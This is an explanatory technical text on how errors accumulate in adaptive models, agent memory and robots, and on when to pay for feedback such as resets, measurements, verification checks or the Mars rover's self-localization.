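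On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a small mathematics model scored 7.7% without adaptation, 15.8% after training on plain votes and 20.8% with a program's checks. Self-training therefore helped considerably even without outside evidence. One reason, according to *TRUER* (2026), is that many responses still get the correct reward when the label is wrong. If 30% of responses give the popular wrong answer, 10% the right one and 60% other wrong ones, the 60% correctly receive no reward, although every rewarded response is wrong. *TRUER* also warns that a checker trained on the model's own consensus can inherit its mistakes, so a second model adds little unless it has evidence of its own.

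### Periodic resets

Short tests can hide this kind of accumulation. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test with runs of 7.5 million images in which one distortion slowly replaces another. They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted network. Their method, also called RDumb, adapts by reducing entropy and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

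| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (filters out unreliable predictions) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (also keeps weights near the original) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA's training objective with resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb uses the same weighted entropy as ETA, so the comparison between them is the most informative. On the medium test, accuracy was 1.1% without resets and 38.9% with them. EATA was the only earlier method to avoid collapse here, but with a different type of network even it performed worse than the unadapted model. Resets work without detecting any error because they limit how long errors can build up, but they also discard anything useful the network has learned.

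Recent work has tried to reduce that loss. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule may reset the network too early or after it has already collapsed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, trigger a reset when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been recently. They restore only the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin, and restore more of them when the increase in concentration is larger.

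On the hardest test, a strong adaptation method called ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with RDumb's resets and 22.2% with Lim and colleagues' method, which also pulls important weights back towards earlier values. On the easy test, all three scored between 49.7% and 51.4%. The researchers chose their settings on a small held-out part of the hard test, which may have favoured their method on that test. In one experiment, lowering the trigger so that it also reset healthy networks improved accuracy. False alarms evidently do little harm when the response is to undo some recent learning, unlike false alarms that interrupt an operation.

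Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined a common alternative to resets. A "teacher" network supplies the targets for a "student", and after each batch the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher(n) = β·teacher(n − 1) + (1 − β)·student(n)

With the usual β = 0.999, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 batches but less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors. Freezing the teacher (β = 1) keeps its errors from growing.

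In one comparison on distorted images, a student with a moving teacher scored 27.3% over a single pass but only 7.9% over 20 passes, which is below the unadapted network's 18.0%. With a frozen teacher, the student scored 28.8% and 31.3%. But freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt, which lowered one strong method's score from 52.8% to 35.4% over 20 passes. When the researchers extended the test to 100 passes, however, a slow-moving teacher used with that method fell well behind the frozen one.

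RDumb remained competitive. With batches of 64 images, it had the highest average over five long tests, at 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of ten, that frozen-teacher method averaged 48.8% and RDumb averaged 46.2%.

All these experiments use classifiers whose answers don't affect the next image. A robot that adapts wrongly also steers itself into different situations, so its errors could build up faster than they did in these tests.

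### False conclusions in long-term memory

An agent can also change after deployment while its network's weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers agents that keep memories and libraries of reusable skills across sessions and revise their rules through reflection. These memories, skills and rules can accumulate error much as weights can.

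Suppose the file-editing agent misreads one ledger and saves the note "this client records reimbursements before tax". In later sessions it retrieves the note, adjusts the figures accordingly and saves a summary that agrees with the note. The summary comes from the same mistake, though it looks like independent confirmation. Starting a new conversation doesn't help, because the agent loads the note again. Even if one note in 100 is false, and the errors are independent, a store of 200 notes has an 87% chance of containing at least one false one.

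The remedies for adapting networks have counterparts for an agent's memory. A designer can periodically restore the memory to an earlier version, or keep the original ledgers unchanged and have the agent consult them instead of its own summaries, much as a student network learns from a frozen teacher. Memory has an advantage over weights because people can read it and delete a single entry. But deleting the first note won't remove the conclusions the agent drew from it unless each entry records its sources.

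### What to do after an alarm

FoMo-FD has no method of recovery, so a designer has to choose a response separately. The main options depend on different conditions:

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state that is safe to remain in | The robot blocks a lane, or leaves a task half done |
| Return to a known state | A saved copy or a reliable way back | The agent repeats the mistake that led to the alarm |
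| Slow down | Time, and errors that shrink at low speed | Errors that grow with time get worse |
| Hand over | A person or backup system that can respond in time | Nobody answers, or the person lacks the context |
| Continue | Reason to think the change is harmless, or that stopping is worse | Further steps build on the error |

Slowing down on a wet floor probably reduces wheel slip, but it gives a gyroscope's bias more time to add heading error. If the robot halves its speed, it takes twice as long to cover the same distance, and the sideways error from that bias doubles. A robot that has lost its position may therefore do better to keep to its normal speed until it reaches the next marker.

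Whether to stop also depends on how often the alarm is correct. In the earlier example, 28% of alarms were real. If blocking the tunnel does 5 units of harm and driving on during a real failure does 10, continuing does 2.8 units of harm on average and is the better choice. If driving on during a real failure does 100 units of harm, the average rises to 28 and the robot should stop.

Stopping is dangerous when the system needs active control to stay safe. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may topple. On the hump-shaped floor, a robot that stops steering while still rolling drifts further from the centre line. These systems need a fallback controller that can land the drone or bring the robot to rest without relying on the sensor or model that triggered the alarm.

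An alarm can also come too late. In the hidden-obstacle example from the survey of world-model safety by Wang and colleagues, the robot may have too little time left to stop. FoMo-FD's alarms came on average 0.98 seconds after a failure began, and 3.4 seconds after for one kind of failure. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s would travel about 2 m before it began to brake with the average delay, and about 7 m with the longer one.

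Software can stop at any moment, but stopping may leave the files in an unsafe state. If the file-editing agent deletes the original ledger and then stops before it has written the last expense file, the entries it had not yet written are lost. The designer can avoid this by having the agent work on a copy and replace the original only when all the files are complete.

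## Whether to spend on smaller errors or on feedback

A designer on a budget has to choose between paying for feedback and correction, through an alarm, a backup copy or a fallback controller, and paying for a more accurate component, such as a gyroscope that drifts less or a language model that makes fewer mistakes. The choice depends on how error grows in the task, because halving the per-step error makes some runs four times as long but barely lengthens others.

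### What halving the per-step error buys

Suppose the tunnel robot can tolerate a position error of D = 1 m, and the amplification is a = 1. A steady bias of b per step produces an error of nb after n steps, which reaches D after D ÷ b steps, so halving b doubles the number of steps. Random noise of typical size σ per step produces a typical error of σ√n, which reaches D after (D ÷ σ)² steps, so halving σ quadruples the number of steps.

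If a is above 1, the error after many steps is roughly b·aⁿ ÷ (a − 1). Halving b halves this error, but it doubles again after another ln 2 ÷ ln a steps. For a = 1.1, that is about seven steps, whether the robot has already driven for 50 or 500.

If a is below 1, the error settles at b ÷ (1 − a), so halving b halves that permanent error. For example, if a robot can tolerate 8 cm of error and a is 0.9, a bias of 1 cm takes it past that limit after 16 steps. With half the bias, the error never exceeds 5 cm, so the robot could drive indefinitely.

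Suppose one mistake ruins a run and the agent gets each step right with probability p. Its horizon, the number of steps it can take before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s, is ln s ÷ ln p. When p is close to 1, ln p is nearly −(1 − p), so halving the chance of a mistake at each step roughly doubles the horizon.

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding feedback instead. It assumes the robot gets one perfect measurement just before its error reaches the limit and uses it to bring the error back to zero.

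| How error behaves | Now | With half the per-step error | With one perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady bias of 1 cm, a = 1 | 100 steps to reach 1 m | 200 steps | 200 steps |
| Random noise of 1 cm, a = 1 | 10,000 steps to a typical error of 1 m | 40,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Steady bias of 1 cm, a = 1.1 | 25 steps to reach 1 m | 32 steps | 50 steps |
| 1% chance of a mistake, no recovery | 69 steps at 50% success | 138 steps | 69 steps |
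| Steady bias of 1 cm, a = 0.9 | Error settles at 10 cm | Error settles at 5 cm | Error is back at 9 cm after 22 steps |

One measurement has the same effect as halving a steady bias, but it takes three to match the effect of halving random noise. When a = 1.1, a single measurement adds more than three times as many steps as halving the bias does.

### How often to pay for a measurement

A measurement has a price, and so does uncertainty. Suppose a perfect measurement costs c points, and the designer charges 1 point per step for each square centimetre of expected squared error. With a = 1 and noise of variance q per step, the error variance is zero just after a measurement, then q, then 2q, and so on up to (n − 1)q on the last step before the next one. If the robot measures every n steps, the average cost per step is

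c ÷ n + q(n − 1) ÷ 2

Waiting longer spreads the price of the measurement over more steps but lets the error grow. The total is lowest where one more step of waiting saves as much as it costs, which means c ÷ n² = q ÷ 2, or

n = √(2c ÷ q)

For c = 50 and q = 0.01 (noise of 1 mm per step), the robot should measure every 100 steps. The total is then about 1.0 point per step, half from measurements and half from error. The interval does not have to be exact, since measuring every 50 or 200 steps raises the total by only a quarter.

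At the best interval, the cost is close to √(2cq), so only the product of c and q matters. Halving either one lowers the cost to about 0.70. In this case, reducing the cost of a measurement and making the robot steadier are nearly interchangeable, and the designer can choose whichever is less expensive to halve.

The comparison depends on what the designer halves. Halving the variance q reduces the typical size of the noise by only 29%. Halving the typical size divides q by four and lowers the cost to 0.50, which matches the advantage that smaller noise had in the table. For a steady bias, the average squared error between measurements is about b²n² ÷ 3, and the lowest cost is proportional to (bc)^(2/3), so halving either the bias or the price of a measurement cuts the cost by 37%.

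### What tips the balance

The near-symmetry between c and q depends on a = 1 and on measurements that are perfect and immediate. Changing one of these conditions at a time, still with c = 50 and q = 0.01, gives the following costs per step at the best interval:

| Situation | Cost now | With half of c | With half of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, perfect and immediate measurements | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
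| a = 1.1 | 2.90 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| Measurements arrive 100 steps late | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| Measurements have an error of 1 cm | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

When errors are amplified at each step, feedback helps more than reducing the noise. With a = 1.1, the robot has to measure every 22 steps instead of every 100, and halving q only extends that interval to 25. If measurements arrive at random, the case for feedback is even stronger, because below the critical observation probability the mean squared error grows without limit, however small the noise is.

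Delayed feedback strengthens the case for making the robot itself more accurate. A perfect measurement that arrives 100 steps late shows where the robot was, and the robot has since accumulated another 100 steps of noise. Measuring more often does not reduce that part of the error, but reducing the noise in each step does.

A robot that takes each reading from a noisy sensor as correct carries the sensor's error into every step. A Kalman filter would reduce this error somewhat by weighting each reading, but the designer may do better to buy a more accurate sensor than to spend on either c or q. Feedback also does not help a policy that responds to it wrongly. The badly cloned policies, for example, drifted further when they observed at every step.

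Whether a mistake can be undone matters even more. Suppose the file-editing agent has to make 200 edits and gets each one right 99% of the time. It finishes without a mistake in 13% of runs, and halving its error rate raises that to 37%. If someone instead checks the file perfectly after every 20 edits, and the agent goes back to a saved copy whenever a check fails, each block of 20 succeeds 82% of the time. The agent eventually completes the task correctly, after an average of about 245 edits and 12 checks. But if each edit triggers a payment that the bank cannot recall, a check after 20 edits can find wrong payments but cannot reverse them. The designer then needs a more accurate agent or a check before each payment.

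### Agents that learn when to measure

A fixed interval doesn't account for changes in how much an agent needs feedback during a task. A robot needs its exact position when approaching a junction, but may not need it on a straight stretch. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent learn when to observe. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the result. It tries to maximize the costed return, which is the total reward minus the total penalty for its observations.

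The AMRL-Q agent builds on Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. AMRL-Q has two entries for every action, one with a measurement and one without. The entries with a measurement start slightly higher, so a new agent measures often. The agent also counts how often each state has followed each action. When it doesn't measure, it draws the next state from those counts and treats it as the true one.

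On Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, AMRL-Q took an average of 18.52 steps and made 10.50 measurements. Ordinary Q-learning took 13.99 steps and had to measure on every one. On Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers, AMRL-Q took 15.30 steps with 12.13 measurements, compared with 14.83 steps for Q-learning. The trade-off looks doubtful on Taxi, where the agent loses 1 point per step and 0.01 per measurement. AMRL-Q lost about 0.47 points by taking more steps and saved about 0.03 by measuring less.

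*Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) also identified a more basic flaw in AMRL-Q. After each step, the method updates both entries for the action, with and without a measurement, using the same reward and next state, but subtracts a penalty from the entry with a measurement. That entry therefore always ends up lower, and the trained agent never measures. This policy is right in a predictable environment, but in an unpredictable one the agent gives up observations that would have been worth the penalty, because nothing in the table represents what it could have done with the information.

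### The act-then-measure rule

Krale and colleagues separate the two decisions. The agent first chooses its action as if all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. To do this, it takes the value that each action would have in each possible state if the agent could always observe the state, and averages those values over its belief. Having chosen the action, it calculates the measuring value:

MV = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s)·[V(s) − Q(s, ã)]

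Here b′ is the belief the agent expects to hold after the action, V(s) is the value of the best choice in state s, and ã is the choice the agent would make next without measuring. The factor γ discounts future rewards. The agent measures if MV is zero or more.

In the paper's example, the agent expects to be in one state with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2, and each state has its own correct action, worth 1 point. Without measuring, the agent chooses the action for the more likely state and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures, it loses c points but always chooses correctly, so it earns 1 − c. Measuring earns at least as much on average when c is no more than 0.2.

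The measuring value counts uncertainty only where it would change the next decision, whereas the square-root formula penalised all of it. If the robot would drive straight ahead from every position it might be in, its measuring value is −c, however uncertain its position is.

The rule can cost the agent something, because it chooses actions without considering how much measuring they will require later. Suppose one route is very slightly better than another but requires a measurement at every step, while the other requires none. The agent takes the slightly better route and then pays for measurements all the way. Krale and colleagues prove that its loss compared with the best possible policy is never more than

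Σₜ γᵗ·c

which is the price of measuring at every step. The proof compares the agent with one that does measure at every step. That second agent always knows its state, so it loses nothing except the price of its measurements. The act-then-measure agent chooses actions by the same rule and decides as well as possible when to measure, so it does at least as well.

For the values in the main experiments, c = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.40 over ten steps and approaches 1 in a very long run. The whole reward for reaching the goal was 1, so the guarantee is weak unless the penalty for each measurement is small compared with the reward for the task. The rule also gives an action no credit for reducing uncertainty, so it would overlook the conformant plan from an earlier section, in which the robot drives into a buffer to remove its position error.

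They tested the rule on a 4 × 4 version of Frozen Lake with three kinds of ice. On the first, the agent always moves as intended. On the second, it has an even chance of sliding two squares instead of one. On the third, the slippery kind, it often moves sideways. The table gives the average reward after training, minus the penalty for measurements. ATMQ follows the act-then-measure rule, and Dyna-ATMQ also trains on a learned model. ACNO-OTP, an earlier method, measures constantly at first and then uses a general planning program on the resulting model.

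| Method | Predictable ice | May slide two squares | Slippery ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMQ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| AMRL-Q | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| ACNO-OTP | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

On predictable ice, the act-then-measure agents learned to stop measuring. On ice where they might slide two squares, they measured an average of 2.5 to 3 times per run and did far better than AMRL-Q, which never measured. On slippery ice, all the methods failed.

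A smaller test checked whether the agents stopped measuring when the penalty for each measurement, c, became too large. One action led to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and the agent could not tell them apart without measuring. An agent that measured and went back to try again after a bad result would earn 1 − c ÷ 0.8 on average, and one that never measured would earn 0.8, so measuring is better when c is below 0.16. At c = 0.10, the ideal score was 0.875. Dyna-ATMQ scored 0.86, but ATMQ scored only 0.76, less than it would have earned by never measuring. As c rose, every method stopped measuring before c reached 0.16. Krale and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned values may be responsible, since the two policies earn nearly the same near the threshold. Most results average only five training runs.

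### Larger networks, and agents that stop looking

Tables work only for small problems. *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to neural networks by changing the environment, not the learning algorithm. When the agent chooses not to measure, the environment shows it the last state it measured, marked as stale.

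They tested this on Cartpole, in which the agent earns a point for each of up to 200 steps that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. With penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points per measurement, the agents' best scores were typically about 190, 180 and 170. A perfect agent that measured at every step would have scored 180, 160 and 140.

An agent earns those scores if it balances the pole perfectly and measures on every other step, which is what the trained agents did at all three measurement penalties. By the square-root formula, tripling the penalty should lengthen the best interval between measurements by about 70%. The agents could not lengthen theirs because they could manage only one step on stale information. On this task, how often they measured depended more on their memory than on the penalty.

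The 2023 study by Bellinger and colleagues found that the same kind of agent learned a riskier habit on other tasks. Once it expected to succeed, it often stopped measuring for the rest of the run. In the video game Pong, this saved many measurements when the agent was right, but when it was wrong, it generally lost the point. Their newer agent cannot stop measuring in this way because it chooses how many times to repeat an action and always measures after the last repetition. On Cartpole, it took 1.27 unmeasured steps for each measured one, compared with 0.37 for the older design, and kept the pole up for longer.

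In the same study, Bellinger and colleagues point out that most of this research gives the agent its reward at every step, even when it has declined to observe the result. In practice, they argue, an agent that doesn't measure the outcome can't know its reward either. A reward is feedback, so an agent that receives one without measuring is better informed than the tunnel robot. Their newer agent gets a small fixed bonus for each measurement it skips and learns its actual reward only when it measures.

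### When the action decides whether an observation arrives

An agent can't always measure the state separately from acting. For example, a doctor may have to choose between an invasive procedure that reveals the patient's condition and a gentler one that reveals little. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) models such tasks by giving each action a its own probability β(a) of revealing the resulting state.

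Because every observation reveals the state completely, the agent needs to remember only the last state it observed and the actions it has taken since. It can therefore choose a sequence of actions after each observation and follow it until the next observation. If the next observation comes after T actions, the value of a sequence is the expected reward over those T steps plus γᵀ times the value of the state that observation reveals.

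They prove that an agent can learn good sequences about as efficiently as agents in comparable fully observed tasks learn single actions. Over K runs, its total shortfall grows roughly with √K. This shortfall is measured against the best policy that receives equally rare observations, so the result doesn't imply that rare observations are harmless. The proof also assumes that the agent can search all possible sequences; in the experiments, it chose from 1,012.

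The experiments used two simulated rivers with six positions each. Every action had the same chance of revealing the agent's position, and this chance varied from 5% to 50% across experiments. In RiverSwim, a large reward lies at the far end, against the current, and the best policy is always to swim upstream. Agents found this policy at every observation rate, but faster when observations were rare, because long commitments carried them far enough upstream to discover the reward. In RiverBalance, the reward is in the middle, and the agent has to keep correcting its position. There, more frequent observations led to higher rewards, and the difference remained after training.

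The measuring value explains the contrast. In RiverSwim the best action is the same everywhere, so a trained agent gains nothing from knowing its position. In RiverBalance the best action depends on which side of the middle the agent is on. The paper's averages come from only five simulations, but the theory predicts the same pattern.

### Measurements that do harm later

So far, each measurement has carried a known penalty that the agent incurs immediately. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies measurements whose negative effects appear only later. Its example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Each day the app can send a suggestion and can also ask the user how committed they feel to being active. The answer helps determine whether a suggestion would be useful, but a user who gets too many questions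 starts to ignore the app.

Gao and colleagues divide the advantage of measuring into two parts:

advantage = E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

u is the user's true state, b is the agent's belief about it, and E is an average over that belief. V₁ is the value of continuing after asking a question, and V₀ is the value of continuing without asking. The part in brackets is the immediate benefit of knowing u instead of guessing. It cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The other part is the question's effect on the user, which can be negative enough to outweigh the benefit. If knowing the user's mood adds 0.2 points today but asking reduces future engagement by 0.3 points, the agent should not ask.

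The tests used 42 simulated users, each modelled on a participant in the HeartSteps programme, and each test was repeated 50 times. When questions did no harm, an agent that always asked did best, and the agent that chose when to ask came close behind. When questions did harm, the choosing agent clearly outperformed both constant asking and never asking in some scenarios, where the right suggestion depended strongly on the user's commitment. In others, never asking won, because the choosing agent had to annoy its users for a while to learn that questions annoyed them. Dyna-ATMQ generally did worse. It assumes that asking carries a fixed penalty the agent can observe, and it sorts continuous quantities into a few categories.

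Gao and colleagues also explain why only some measurements become unnecessary. An agent that pays to observe its reward can eventually stop, because its estimate of the average reward becomes accurate. An agent that pays to observe the state may have to keep paying even with a perfect model, because the state changes at random. For a designer, the first is a training expense and the second is a running cost. The bookkeeper who teaches the file-editing agent what counts as a travel expense may be needed for only a month, but a reviewer who looks for dropped entries is needed as long as the agent keeps dropping them.

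### Choosing which answers to verify

For language-model agents, a measurement often means having someone or something else check an answer. A designer who can't check every answer has to choose which ones to check, and one obvious policy is to check those on which several copies of the agent disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when that policy works.

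In the model, nine workers each vote yes or no, and the majority decides. Normally each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence, such as a misleading document, and most of them are wrong. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's decision. The calculation covers all 512 possible patterns of votes, so the results are exact for the model, but it did not use a language model.

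One policy checks votes of five to four or six to three. Another checks the same share of cases at random. The last ranks votes by how much a check would reduce the chance of error, calculated as the majority's error rate at that vote margin minus the verifier's error rate.

| Workers' error rate with bad evidence | Cases checked | Wrong without checks | Wrong after checking close votes | Wrong after random checks | Wrong after ranked checks |
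|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When bad evidence misleads 90% of the workers, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because a policy of checking only disagreements misses every unanimous error. All nine workers are right in 0.8⁹ = 13.4% of cases with good evidence, and all nine are wrong in 0.9⁹ = 38.7% of cases with bad evidence. Good evidence is nine times as common, so unanimous right answers make up 12.1% of all cases and unanimous wrong ones 3.9%, which means almost one unanimous vote in four is wrong.

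A verifier that relies on the same bad document as the workers may be worse than no verifier. If it is always wrong when the document is bad, checking everything produces an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%, slightly higher than the 11.57% without any checks. Of the close-vote policies tested with that verifier, checking only five-to-four votes worked best, lowering the error rate to 10.39%. These checks cost money and provide little feedback, because the verifier has no information that the workers lacked.

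To rank votes this way, the designer must know how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each margin. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating this from cases with trusted answers, drawn from unanimous votes as well as close ones. The designer therefore has to use some of the feedback budget to find out where feedback is most useful.

### A rover that had to wait for its position

NASA's Mars rover Perseverance has to drive on instructions written in advance, because its operators on Earth cannot steer it around a rock in real time. Mars is about 225 million km from Earth on average, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to make the trip, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so the rover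 has already acted on the previous instruction by the time a new one arrives.

The operators instead send a list of waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For two drives in December 2025, engineers had Anthropic's Claude models choose the waypoints, using the same images and data that human planners use. Following such a plan is the longer-term difficulty, because the rover can observe the ground around it but until recently could not work out its position on the map by itself.

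Perseverance navigated by dead reckoning between corrections from Earth, which could take a day or more. NASA JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location* reports that tiny errors added up during each drive until the rover's estimate of its position could be off by as much as 35 m. The rover might then stop early because it calculated that it could be too close to dangerous ground. After every drive it sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it with orbital images and sent back the rover's location with its next instructions. In *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, JPL roboticist Vandi Verma compared this to being alone in a desert with "one phone call a day" to ask for your location.

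In February 2026, the rover began doing this matching itself. It stops, takes a panorama, compares it with an orbital map stored on board, and locates itself to within about 25 cm. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* dates the first two uses in regular operations to 2 and 16 February. The calculation takes about two minutes, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *NASA Gives Perseverance Rover Its Own GPS on Mars*.

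The engineers thus worked on getting feedback faster, and the rover's drift per metre did not change. If waiting time were the only drawback of a position fix, that drawback would have shrunk from at least 1,440 minutes to about two, a factor of 720. By the square-root formula, the rover should then fix its position about 27 times as often, and the combined loss from waiting and position error should fall by the same factor. This is a rough guide, because the formula assumes random drift and perfect fixes. But no plausible improvement in the rover's motion sensing would have had an effect of that size, because it would have had to reduce the typical random error per step by a factor of 27.

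NASA now expects to be able to send the rover "potentially unlimited distances" without contact with Earth, but this depends on the rover matching its panorama to the right part of the map. After a wrong match, it would drive on from a false position with a stated error of 25 cm, whereas a rover that has drifted has an estimate of its uncertainty and can stop before it reaches dangerous ground.
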